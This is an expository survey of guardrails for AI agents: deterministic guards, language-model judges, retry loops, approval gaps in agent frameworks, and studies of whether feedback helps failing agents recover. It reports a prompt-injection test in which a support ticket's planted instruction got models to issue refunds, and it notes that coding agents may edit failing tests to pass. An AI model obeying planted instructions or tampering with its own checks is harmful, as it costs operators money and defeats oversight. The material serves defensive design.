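Checking a set of rules can be much harder than enforcing it. Someone writing rules might want to know whether they can ever reject anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program. The proof turns a program into a set of rules that the agent violates exactly when the simulated program halts, so a perfect rule checker would solve the halting problem. The guard for those rules would still be easy to run, because it only has to update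 the counters one step at a time.

The question becomes decidable under tighter restrictions. Counters may only go up, code may compare them only with fixed numbers, and each order's counter must be independent of the others. Under these conditions a checker can answer using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rules. It can do so for two reasons:

- Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters. With a cap of 80 whole dollars, the checker needs only the values 0 to 80 and one more for anything higher.
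- If the agent can break the rule across many orders, it can also break it on one order alone. The checker therefore has to examine only one.

A flat cap of $80 on every order would meet these restrictions, but R1 does not, because it compares the refunds with what the customer paid, which differs between orders. If a customer can add to her payment, the amount paid is a second rising counter. Subtracting the refunds from it gives the balance still available for refunds, which can go up or down. Ray notes that comparing counters with each other can make them as powerful as counters that go down, which brings back undecidability.

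The marketplace can still enforce R1, because recognizing a bad prefix takes one addition and one comparison. But a large rulebook with many such comparisons may be impossible to check automatically for rules that never fire.

### When blocking an action is dangerous

Ray's proof assumes that a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking can never complete a bad prefix. The proof in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* relies on the same assumption. The assumption fits a payment system fairly well, because money stays where it is until somebody moves it, but it does not fit a car in motion, which keeps moving when an action is blocked.

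Pandya and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe the problem with a function ℓ(s) that measures how far a state s is from failure and turns negative once failure occurs. For an agent in a given state, they define

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)).

V is the agent's smallest margin from failure if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, no choice of actions will prevent failure. A guard therefore has to act while V is at least zero and choose an action that keeps it there, which blocking may not do.

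One test uses an online shopping cart that must cost no more than $50 at checkout. The agent can remove at most five items before then. If the cart holds seven items at $20 each, removing five brings the total to $40, which is within the budget. But if a guard blocks one removal and the agent loses that turn, it can remove only four items, and the cart will cost at least $60.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to detect danger and choose how to get out of it. It kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the training and seven for GPT-4o, which had no special training. Eight carts are too few to say much about the size of the difference.

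The driving simulation is more informative. The model reads a text description of the road and steers a car past obstacles. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with exact information about the car's position reached the goal in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-4o did so in 31.7%.

The experiments also compared ReGuard with a guard that could only stop the run. This guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. The car reached its destination no more often with this guard than with none. Pairing the guard with a policy for steering out of danger helped little, because it had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late for the car to steer away.

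ReGuard is a trained model and makes mistakes that a deterministic guard would not. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail. Zhou and colleagues give a simple argument for keeping such a model out of the safety check. Suppose the rule forbids any action that scores below a threshold θ, and a model estimates scores to within an error ε. If an action's true score is below θ by less than ε, the model may let it through, whereas an exact check would always stop it.

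An exact check is not enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues also rely on their trusted solver, which, like a shield, always has a permitted action to offer. The refund agent has no such solver, so its designers should check whether each rule could be broken while the agent does nothing. R1 and R3 could not. But suppose the marketplace also issued payment cards, with a rule that no card stays active for more than an hour after its owner reports it stolen. Blocking the agent for that hour would break the rule. The guard would need to run an approved default, such as fixed code that freezes the card, before the hour was up.

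### Actions that never reach the guard

In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, the protected system could only advise a simulated driver, who decided what to do. ReGuard received the correct steering action and had to phrase it persuasively. When it stepped in at risky moments, crashes and other failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Some failures were to be expected, because nothing checked the driver's actions before they took effect.

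Software can have the same weakness when its designers believe that everything passes through a check. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this on six agent frameworks, which are libraries that run an agent's tool calls. He looked at their controls for pausing a run for human approval, canceling it and limiting its time. The guard-and-judge design depends on such controls, because a run that exhausts its retry budget has to stop or go to a person.

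Khan first tested the frameworks on small scripted workflows with no language model, so that the results would depend only on the framework. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. The other five, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can ask for approval first. In all five, if the agent started two branches at once and one needed approval, the framework paused only that branch. An email or payment on the other branch went out while the person was still deciding, and rejecting the request could not undo it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did.

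Khan calls this a mismatch between what operators expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves their maintainers to say which cases are bugs. Some developers may regard it as ordinary parallel execution. Whether or not it is a bug, a marketplace that relied on the pause to hold a payment could lose the money.

The other controls had gaps too:

- In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming after approval ran the interrupted step again from the start. An action that came before the pause in that step happened twice.
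- In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could complete its action after the caller had learned that the run was canceled.
- With several frameworks, an action took effect after the caller had received a timeout. The Agents SDK avoids one form of this by refusing to set a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

How often the approval gap matters depends on how often models request actions in parallel. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the model requested the risky action alongside others, and each time the risky action happened during the pause. GPT-4o made such requests in 44% of its runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% and a DeepSeek model in none.

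The problem was less severe on more natural tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude usually looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. Of 71 batches that included an action needing approval, none combined it with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o combined two changes in nine batches. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Designers therefore can't rely on a model's usual behavior to keep actions in order.

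An attacker can also encourage the dangerous pattern. In another test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. The models followed it in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went out before anyone could reject it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must call before it acts. SoundGate releases the action, holds it for approval or refuses it. It also refuses actions from canceled runs and repeats of actions it has already released. With SoundGate in place, the risky action did not go through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The program is small, but an early version could still release the same held action twice. Khan found the error by running random sequences of requests.

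SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every tool calls it before acting. The easiest approach is for developers to wrap each tool in code that makes this call, but a tool they forget to wrap will act unchecked. Khan also used the operating system to block a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error, which somebody will probably notice. Tools that act through shared files or local connections to other programs need further restrictions. For refunds, the marketplace could give the payment system's credentials only to the guard, so that no other part of the software could pay anyone.

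SoundGate does not guarantee liveness. If the person who should approve an action is away, the action waits indefinitely. Khan demonstrates a timer that rejects the action after a set period, so the agent at least gets an answer.

### When the guard's information is wrong

Suppose the agent has refunded $50 of the $80 and requests another $30. The payment goes through, but the tool reports a timeout. A guard that counts only reported successes leaves its counter at $50, accepts a second attempt, and lets the total reach $110. Its arithmetic is correct both times, but its counter omits the first $30 payment. The guard would be safer if it counted a refund as soon as it accepted it, and subtracted it only if the payment system confirmed that no money moved.

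Two simultaneous requests can cause the same error. If the guard checks both $30 refunds before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $80. The guard has to check and record one request before it considers the next, as SoundGate does.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* is unusually explicit about what a guard must assume. The agent fills in a structured form for each action, and fixed code translates the form into logic. A program called a solver then looks for a contradiction among the action, the recorded state and a set of rules called axioms. The safety proof assumes that the form accurately describes what the action will do, including its side effects. It also assumes that the agent cannot alter the axioms or the recorded state, and that every action passes through the check.

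The same paper tests a guard on a transfer system with a daily limit of 500, which only an account with a privilege level of at least 10 may change. The guard records the running total, so it blocked agents that split a large transfer into small ones. It also blocked agents that tried to raise the limit first. A simpler check that looked at each request separately often let such sequences through. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for a language-model judge. The test covered only a few patterns of attack, so it shows how the guard works but is limited evidence of how secure it is.

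The assumption about the form requires it to be complete as well as truthful. The solver looks for any outcome consistent with the action and the axioms, which is enough only if the form fixes every value that matters. Suppose a form said "refund this order" but left out the amount. The solver could set the amount to zero and find no contradiction, while the payment system refunded all $80. The prototype rejects forms that don't match its format, but its designers still have to include every relevant field in that format.

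A guard also depends on the source of each value it checks. The guard for R1 should read the amount paid from the payment records. If it accepted the agent's own figure, or read an order record that the agent could edit, the agent could raise the limit by changing a number. Ray's daily cap similarly requires the date of each transfer to come from a trusted clock.

Even with accurate information, a deterministic guard enforces the rule as written, which may differ from the rule that was intended. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* identifies missing axioms as a deeper limitation of its approach, because an agent can exploit a missing rule while obeying all the others.

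## How does an agent loop with a guard and a judge work?

A guard with the right rule and accurate records can keep refunds within the limit, but it doesn't settle any claims. After a rejection, the agent still has to find an action the guard will accept, and the judge is meant to help the agent find one.

Suppose a customer bought a lamp with a list price of $95. She used a $15 coupon, so she paid $80. The lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back. With an advisory judge and a budget of three attempts, the run might go like this:

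1. The agent takes the list price from the order record and proposes a refund of $95.
2. The guard adds $95 to the $0 already refunded, compares the total with the $80 payment, and rejects the proposal. No money moves.
3. The judge reads the proposal, the guard's reason and the trace so far. It explains that the agent overlooked the coupon, and suggests refunding what the customer actually paid.
4. The agent proposes $80. The guard accepts, the payment system sends the money, and the order's counter rises to $80.

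In this case a capable agent would probably have recovered by itself, because the guard's reason already contains the figure $80. A judge is more useful when code can detect an error but not its cause. For example, a failed software test may show only that a program returned 7 instead of 12.

### Thompson's dual-state architecture

Thompson's *Managing the Stochastic* formalizes a loop like this for agents that write code. Its "dual-state" architecture separates workflow state from environment state. The workflow state records which steps have passed their guards. The environment state holds whatever the model has generated and the context, which is the text the model will read on its next attempt. If the refund agent has to find the order, pay the customer and notify the merchant, its workflow state is three yes-or-no values, while its environment state could contain almost any text.

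Each step is an atomic action pair, which joins one act of generation to the guard that tests the result. The guard takes an output *a* and a context *C*, and returns a verdict *v* and some feedback *φ*, such as an error message:

G(a, C) = (v, φ).

If the verdict is "accept", the workflow moves on. If it is "reject", the workflow state *s* stays as it was, the feedback joins the context, and the retry count *r* goes up by one:

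s′ = s, C′ = C ∪ {φ}, r′ = r + 1.

For a single step, the algorithm is roughly this:

```
context ← task description
repeat until the retry budget runs out:
    output ← model(context)
    verdict, feedback ← guard(output, context)
    if verdict is "accept":
        mark the step as passed
        go to the next step
    context ← context + feedback
stop and report failure
```

A failure therefore changes what the model reads next without advancing the workflow. The model can write that it has finished, but only the guard's verdict can mark the step as passed. This also keeps the control logic small, because *N* guards allow at most 2^N workflow states, however many texts the model might produce. A workflow that takes its steps in a fixed order visits only *N* + 1 of those states.

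The context grows with every failure. Thompson warns that many retries or long error messages could fill the model's context window, which limits how much text it can read at once.

Thompson proposes the judge only as future work and calls it a "coach". The coach would be a language model that reads the failed output and the guard's feedback and writes better guidance for the next attempt. In the pseudocode, it would replace the line that adds the feedback to the context. The guard would stay deterministic, and Thompson describes the arrangement as decoupling safety from liveness.

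A rejected program does no harm, and neither does a rejected plan in LLM-Modulo. For refunds, the "output" has to be the proposed tool call. An agent that paid the refund before submitting the result for checking would follow the same pseudocode but cost the marketplace money.

### The first tests, on small models

Thompson tested the loop, without a coach, on 13 models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. They had to write three programs: a cache that discards the items unused for longest, an engine that fills in text templates, and a password checker whose rules involve prime numbers. The guard ran each program against a set of tests and returned any errors. Thompson compared a single attempt with a guarded loop that had a retry limit of 3, using 50 trials for each model and task. Some of the results were:

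| Model | Task | Single attempt | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (15 billion) | Password checker | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion) | Cache | 48% | 98% |
| Yi-Coder (9 billion) | Template engine | 56% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion) | Template engine | 4% | 18% |
| Phi4-Mini (3.8 billion) | Cache | 60% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | Cache | 0% | 0% |

For models that could follow the instructions at all, the loop raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much compute as a single attempt. The weakest models gained almost nothing. Phi4-Mini could sometimes write the cache but never the password checker, so whether a model is good enough for the loop depends on the task.

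The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. If Yi-Coder had made four independent attempts at the template engine, each with a 56% chance of success, at least one would have worked in about 96% of runs (1 − 0.44⁴ ≈ 0.96). Its 98% success rate is close to that, so there is little sign that the error messages helped. The guard is still essential, because without it there would be no way to know which attempt to keep.

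StarCoder2's result on the password checker looks like better evidence for feedback, since repeating an attempt that never works gains nothing, but the guarded and single-attempt conditions seem to have differed in some other way too. All 50 first attempts failed in the single-attempt condition. If they had all failed in the guarded condition, each run would have needed at least one retry, but the average was only 0.84. Some guarded runs must therefore have passed on the first try or stopped early. The smallest DeepSeek model's retry count on the cache is also odd, because it averaged 3.94 when the limit was supposed to be 3.

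Thompson has released the loop as a software package called AtomicGuard. Its documentation gives different figures for Yi-Coder on the template engine, 35% rising to 90%, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain. The models tested are also far weaker than the ones companies now use as agents. Still, the tests show that a simple loop with a deterministic check can make an unreliable code generator much more reliable on some small tasks.

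In a second experiment, the model wrote the tests as well as the program. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded in 70% of trials across six tasks, but in only 14% on the password checker. The 7-billion-parameter version never succeeded on the password checker, although it had passed every time in the guarded loop of the first experiment. The models often wrote tests that required the wrong result, such as error messages in the wrong order, so the guard rejected correct programs. The guard ran the tests deterministically, but their requirements came from a language model. Thompson suggests having a person check the tests before the model starts on the program.

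Tests can also be too weak, like Necula's policy for adding up a list. In AtomicGuard's introductory example, the guard for an addition function checks only that the code is valid Python and that `add(2, 3)` equals 5, so a function that always returns 5 would pass.

### When another attempt won't help

The basic loop retries after every rejection. But if the marketplace has already refunded the whole $80 and the agent proposes another $10, the guard will reject that and any smaller amount, so retrying can only waste the budget. In March 2026, Thompson revised the paper under the title *The Dual-State Architecture for Reliable LLM Agents*, giving guards a third verdict and adding levels of recovery. Other designs have made similar additions.

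*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which presents a language for dividing software work between people and agents, distinguishes repairable violations from blockers. A repairable violation starts a subtask to fix the problem, and the original task is then validated again. A blocker halts the run immediately and sends the reasons to a person. If the agent runs out of allowed repairs, the remaining violations count as blockers too. Only a person can resume the work after a halt, which begins a new trace. The marketplace could classify "amount too high" as repairable and "order already refunded in full" as a blocker.

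*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes three levels of recovery instead. The system first retries the failed step, then patches the step's configuration, and finally requests a new plan. A counter on each step enforces this sequence by blocking a patch before a retry and a new plan before a patch. The sequence makes sense because a new plan uses the most resources and is the least predictable option. But a step always gets at least one retry, even when the cause of the failure makes success impossible. In the example of the order with nothing left to refund, going straight to a person would be better.

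### Workers, gates and budgets

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the loop with more attention to who can tamper with what. A bounded loop is a triple (W, G, B), where W is a worker (here the agent), G is an independent gate (the paper's term for a guard), and B is a declared budget that includes a maximum number of attempts. The worker changes files in a workspace, the gate reads them, and the cycle repeats until the gate passes the work or the budget runs out. The procedure ignores any announcement by the worker that it has finished.

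Their gate is independent if it meets three conditions:

- The worker and the gate are separate objects.
- The gate doesn't read the worker's account of what it did.
- The worker can't write to the gate's code.

A validation step in the same code repository as the work often meets only the first condition. A coding agent might make a failing test pass by editing it. To prevent this, the loop's author lists in advance the files the worker may not change, including the gate's code and its reference data. The software rescans the workspace after every turn. If the worker has changed a protected file, or added a file that changes which tests will run, the software does not send the work to the gate.

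The second condition matters especially for language models, because an agent that describes its work persuasively could influence a checker that reads the description. An advisory judge doesn't meet this condition, since it needs the trace to work out what went wrong, but that is acceptable as long as its verdict has no authority.

A gate in this system can return "pass", "reject" or "incapacity". Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve "incapacity" for cases where the gate itself can't work, because somebody called it incorrectly or a protected file is missing. If the agent hands in an empty or garbled file, the gate should return "reject". Returning "incapacity" instead ends a live run with an error, so the agent can't repair the file.

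It also distorts measurements. The researchers tested their gates on 233 altered files, some of them deliberately broken. At first, 84 of these received a verdict of incapacity, because 24 checkers used that verdict for bad work. The false-accept rate excluded those cases, so it looked perfect.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had a related problem with a loop that reported four failed attempts on every run. A missing setting had made the agent program exit at once, so it never attempted anything. A judge asked to explain those failures would have been diagnosing work that was never done. The log needs independent evidence that an attempt took place, as well as a verdict on its result.

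### How much authority should the judge have?

So far the judge has only commented on rejected proposals. Some systems have it assess every proposal, and then its authority matters. Besides advisory and veto judges, there can be overriding judges, which can approve what the guard rejects. Here is what each could do to the customer with the broken lamp:

| Judge | An action runs if | Judge wrongly approves $95 | Judge wrongly objects to $80 |
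|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The guard accepts | The guard blocks it, though the agent may waste attempts on it | The $80 goes out anyway |
| Veto | The guard and the judge both accept | The guard blocks it | The customer waits until the judge relents or a person steps in |
| Overriding | Either one accepts | The $95 goes out and breaks R1 | The $80 goes out anyway |

The advisory judge works well in this example, but its advice can still do some damage. Suppose that after the first rejection its advice is to subtract the coupon from the payment as well as from the list price. The agent then proposes $65, and the guard accepts because that is below the $80 limit. R1 still holds, but the customer is $15 short, and she won't get the rest unless somebody notices. A guard for R1 restricts what a bad judge can bring about, but it still accepts wrong amounts below $80.

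Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a theorem about veto judges. For any check G, α(G) is the share of wrong actions it accepts, and β(G) is the share of right actions it rejects.

Now combine a guard G with a judge J so that an action runs only if both accept it. The theorem states that

α(G ∧ J) ≤ α(G) and β(G ∧ J) ≥ β(G).

The pair accepts a wrong action only if the guard accepts it, so the pair's false accepts are a subset of the guard's. Both false-accept rates have the same denominator, the number of wrong actions, which gives the first inequality. Similarly, the pair rejects every right action that the guard rejects, and possibly more, which gives the second.

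For example, suppose that out of 100 wrong refunds and 100 right ones, the guard accepts 4 of the wrong ones and rejects 2 of the right ones. The judge then objects to 3 of the 4 wrong refunds that the guard accepted, and to 10 of the 98 right ones. Together they make 1 false accept and 12 false rejects. A judge that approved everything would leave the guard's 4 false accepts, and no judge could increase that number.

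Like the induction for advisory judges, the proof holds whether or not the judge is accurate or honest. But an attacker who persuaded a veto judge to reject everything would stop all refunds.

If acceptance by either the guard or the judge is enough, the inequalities reverse. If the judge wrongly approved 5 of the 96 bad refunds that the guard had stopped, false accepts would rise from 4 to 9. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore allows only the "and" combination and raises an error if someone configures any other.

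Guards sometimes reject actions they should allow. Sending the claim to a person, or correcting the guard's records, deals with this without letting persuasive text trigger a payment. Suppose the customer had paid a further $20 for express delivery and the guard's records left it out. The guard would then reject a valid $100 refund. A judge that had read her receipt might catch the mistake, which is a reason to let judges override guards, but it might equally accept a forged receipt.

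Whether the judge should advise or have a veto depends on the rule. An advisory judge does not change the guard's rate of false accepts or false rejects on any given proposal. If the guard for R1 has accurate records, it makes no false accepts, so a veto could only add false rejects. For R3, a judge with a veto could catch some of the messages that a list of forbidden words misses, but could also block some harmless ones.

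The theorem covers a single verdict on a given proposal, not a series of retries against a guard with a gap.

### PROCTOR's critic and teacher

Wahi built a system, PROCTOR, that uses language models as both advisory and veto judges. It improves the prompts of AI systems that review contracts, check compliance with policies or assess the quality of code. The "action" that needs approval is therefore an edit to a prompt. PROCTOR divides the work among four roles:

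- The **Critic** reads the cases that the current prompt gets wrong and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any prompt text.
- The **Optimizer** drafts a small edit based on the diagnosis, but it can't test or apply the edit.
- The **Teacher** grades the draft against a rubric, which covers questions such as whether the new instruction is general enough.
- The **Orchestrator** runs the mechanical checks and the tests, and applies edits that qualify. It is the only component with tools.

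The Critic is an advisory judge because its diagnosis influences the next draft but doesn't approve anything. Separating diagnosis from drafting is meant to stop a model from inventing an explanation to justify an edit it already favors. The Teacher is a veto judge. Wahi keeps it because no mechanical rule can determine whether an edit teaches a general principle or just fits a test case.

Write S for the current prompt, p for a proposed edit and S ⊕ p for the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, T(p) is the Teacher's verdict in the same form, and R is the share of training cases that a prompt gets right. The Orchestrator applies the edit only if

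M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The system rejects any edit that fails a mechanical check, regardless of the Teacher's judgment. It later measures whether an edit works by running the new prompt, so the Teacher never decides that either.

Each kind of failure has its own retry loop, with a limit of three attempts. If a draft fails a mechanical check, the Optimizer receives the exact reason, and the draft doesn't go to the Teacher. If the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer revises it using the Teacher's comments, and the new version must pass the mechanical checks before the Teacher grades it. If an applied edit lowers the pass rate, the Critic examines the newly failing cases, and the Optimizer tries to repair them without losing what the edit had fixed. If all three attempts fail, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

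The arrangement depends on being able to undo an edit. PROCTOR can apply a change, measure the result and revert the change if necessary. The refund agent can't test a payment this way because it can't undo the payment afterward.

The rule depends partly on the judgment of language models. Wahi describes the Orchestrator as an agent, so unless ordinary code enforces the checks, the design relies on the agent to run them and abide by them. In two of the ten test suites, which cover free-form contract work, a language model decides whether each answer passes, so the pass rate R for those suites measures how often the model approves an answer. The suites are also small, with 9 to 100 cases, and rerunning one with nothing changed could shift the result by a case. In the smallest suites, chance could therefore decide whether an edit is kept.

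### Guards and judges in released software

Commercial agent software varies in how much of this loop it includes. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined an agent harness (the software that runs a model's loop and tools) that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness gives one objective to a series of fresh workers, up to a maximum number of rounds. DeepSeek acknowledges in its documentation that completion is "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The harness checks who is entitled to declare the work complete, but it doesn't check whether the work is complete. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a feature, which Microsoft labels experimental, that can rerun an agent a limited number of times based on evaluators or fixed conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that these evaluators run inside the same software as the agent, so they don't meet the paper's definition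 of independence.

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow software company Temporal, is a closer match to a guard with a veto judge. It moderates text that users submit. Claude classifies each message as "safe", "review" or "block". Fixed rules then search the message for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match changes the verdict to "block", and the rules can never make a verdict more lenient.

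In the recipe's example, a user writes "Great product!" and adds an email address for "a special deal". Claude classifies the message as safe, but the rule against email addresses blocks it. The system keeps Claude's reasoning with the reason for the block, so reviewers can read both.

Temporal presents this as rules overriding a model. It is the "and" combination, in which a message gets through only if it trips no rule and Claude doesn't block it. As usual with this combination, some harmless messages are rejected. The message "I emailed help@example.com twice and nobody answered" would also trip the rule and be blocked, even if Claude judged the complaint harmless.

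The recipe allows three attempts at calls to Claude that fail for technical reasons, such as a busy server, but it doesn't ask the user to rewrite a blocked message. To turn the recipe into the loop described here, a developer would have to send the rule's reason and Claude's explanation back to whoever wrote the message, then run both checks again on the new version.

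## Does a judge's feedback help a failing agent recover?

Sending the agent an explanation takes an extra model call, and the agent might have succeeded on its next attempt anyway. A fair test therefore compares an agent that gets explanations with the same agent making the same number of attempts without them. Thompson's first tests lacked this comparison.

Suppose the guard has rejected three refunds in a row. A judge might identify that the agent opened the wrong order several steps earlier. It might expand a terse reason such as "limit exceeded" into feedback the agent can act on, or detect that all three proposals were the same. It might also advise that a fourth attempt is pointless and that the agent should look up the order again or pass the claim to a person. Not all of this requires a language model, since a line of code can detect three identical proposals.

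### Early doubts

The first careful tests were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models reviewing their own answers to reasoning questions without outside information often replaced right answers with wrong ones. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) found that having models repair programs that failed their tests often gained little over using the same computation to write new programs, though explanations from a stronger model or a person helped more.

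Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on puzzles and planning in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. As in the graph-coloring experiment with GPT-4, models did worse when they checked their own answers. Models did better with a reliable external checker, and most of that improvement remained even when the checker only told the model to try again.

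### Finding the step that went wrong

The models in those studies are now out of date, but *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, follows company policy and changes records in a database. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit failed and the agent couldn't close the account. When the agent tried to diagnose the problem, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call.

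Mistakes like this often come well before the failure is visible. Qwen3.7-max failed 83 of the 97 banking tasks on its first attempt. In 78 of those runs it made a wrong tool call or left out a necessary one, and the first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the final failure.

AgentTether examines the trace after a failed run. It links steps that share data or errors, and two statistical detectors pick out the unusual ones. One detector learned what normal runs look like from 21,143 successful traces of other tasks. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then reads these steps, names a likely cause and writes guidance for the next attempt. The system also records which problems earlier attempts fixed. The full version also monitors the new attempt and sends a reminder if the agent strays from the guidance.

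Every method had up to three retries on the banking tasks that the agent had failed. They repaired this many:

| Help given to the agent | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 83 | 15 of 86 |
| The benchmark's assessment of the failed run | 17 of 83 | Not reported |
| The agent's own reflection on the failed run | 22 of 83 | Not reported |
| AgentTether's guidance before each retry | 39 of 83 | 52 of 86 |
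| The same guidance, plus reminders during the retry | 49 of 83 | 56 of 86 |

The number of retries was the same, so extra attempts can't explain the difference between 22 repairs and 49. Self-reflection did no better than blind retrying, so the early doubts still hold for this newer model on these tasks. The benchmark's own assessment, which covered only the outcome, didn't help either.

The gain doesn't come from the language model's explanations alone. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the detector trained on successful runs, the system repaired 23 of the 83 tasks, almost the same as blind retrying. DeepSeek's diagnoses were apparently of little use without good suspect steps to work from. The detector's importance is a little surprising, because the system's top suspect was a median of 5.5 steps from the first violated step, against 6.0 for a simple rule that favored recent steps.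 *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to check such methods against simple rules. In one of its tests, a fault-finding method that needed no labeled examples failed to beat a rule that ignored what the steps contained.

There was also much less to gain on easier tasks. In τ-bench's retail domain, which is closer to the refund agent's work, blind retrying repaired 23 of 26 failed tasks and AgentTether repaired 25. And the benchmark made recovery easier than it would be in practice, because it determined whether each run had failed and let the agent start over. A marketplace has no evaluator with the correct refund to check against, and it can't rerun a conversation after sending the money.

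### When a correct diagnosis isn't enough

A judge can diagnose a failure correctly without helping the agent recover. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) tests a diagnostic system called PROBE on 257 failed runs. Each retry used the same agent, tools and budget, so only the added information differed. PROBE's first diagnosis was correct for 65% of the runs, but the agent recovered in only 22%. It recovered in 2% when told only that the run had failed, and in 9% when given a summary of the failed run written by the same model that PROBE used. The way PROBE organized its diagnosis therefore seems to have mattered.

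Coding agents often fail even after finding the right code to change. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In 60–69% of the failures by capable models, the agent had edited the right functions but written a bad patch. If a judge had only pointed to those functions, its feedback would have given the agent no new information.

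Thompson's later experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, is an extreme case. Over 99 runs, feedback changed the model's output every time, but no run produced a finished patch. The model recovered from 37.5% of its failures when writing tests and from none when writing patches. The 37.5% figure doesn't show how many of the tests would have passed on another attempt without feedback.

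An agent may also follow good advice at first and then stop. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 retries for violations of AgentTether's guidance. At first, 99% complied, but the share with no violations fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and to less than half by the thirteenth. This helps explain why reminders raised the number of repairs. Of the banking tasks, 13 succeeded only with reminders and 3 only without them.

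*EviACT* (2026) compares advice with enforcement more directly, on 300 software bugs. The agent fixed 72.7% of them when it received the system's evidence only as advice, and 81.0% when the system also acted on the evidence, for example by restricting the agent to the three files most likely to contain the bug. Afoud and Wu's worry that agents may ignore advice is therefore reasonable. But forcing an agent to follow a wrong diagnosis could keep it from finding the correct repair, and in the refund agent's case a person would then have to lift the restriction.

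### How much can the guard's own message do?

Designers can improve the guard's error messages before adding a judge. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A language model answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in particular situations, and a solver checked its answers. The experiment kept the model and prompt fixed and varied only what the solver returned after a wrong answer.

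After up to five repairs, accuracy ranged from 55.4% to 98.5%, depending on the feedback message. Accuracy was 18.5 points lower when the message listed the violated requirements than when it included a counterexample, a specific situation in which the answer was wrong. The solver produced the counterexamples without a judge. The guard for R1 can similarly replace "limit exceeded" with "$50 of the $80 payment has already been refunded, so another $40 would bring the total to $90".

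Some errors need more explanation than code can supply. In *From Failing to Passing* (2026), two fairly small coding models saw the errors from their failed programs and tried again. This repaired at most 7.9% of the failures, because the models often couldn't connect an error with what the program was supposed to do, and they kept making similar mistakes. A method that also rewrote the task description, using rules learned beforehand, repaired 11.6% to 25.8%. Both methods used the error messages, so they alone don't explain the improvement.

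*FeedbackEval* (2025) compares test messages with explanations written by language models. On average, test messages led to successful repairs in 57.9% of cases, the better kind of model-written feedback in 62.9%, and mixed feedback in 63.6%. A weaker kind of model-written feedback did worse than the test messages for all five models on all three sets of programs. Replacing an error message with a model's account of it can therefore lose useful information, so it is safer to send the agent both.

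Other experiments separate the effect of feedback from luck by comparing it with fresh starts. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a verifier to check plans written by a model. On one set of problems, with the same limits on attempts, the share of situations covered by verified plans was about 14 percentage points higher with the verifier's feedback than with independent restarts. On another set, restarts closed most of the gap between a single attempt and the full system. The paper also cites earlier work on deterministic tasks in which fresh attempts did as well as feedback.

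*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) tests models on finding loop invariants, which are conditions that hold each time a program repeats a loop. To account for luck, the paper separately counts problems that a model solved with a formal verifier's feedback after failing in all five runs without it. A sixth fresh run might have solved some of these. With feedback, GPT-4.1-mini solved 439 problems, only six fewer than the larger GPT-4.1.

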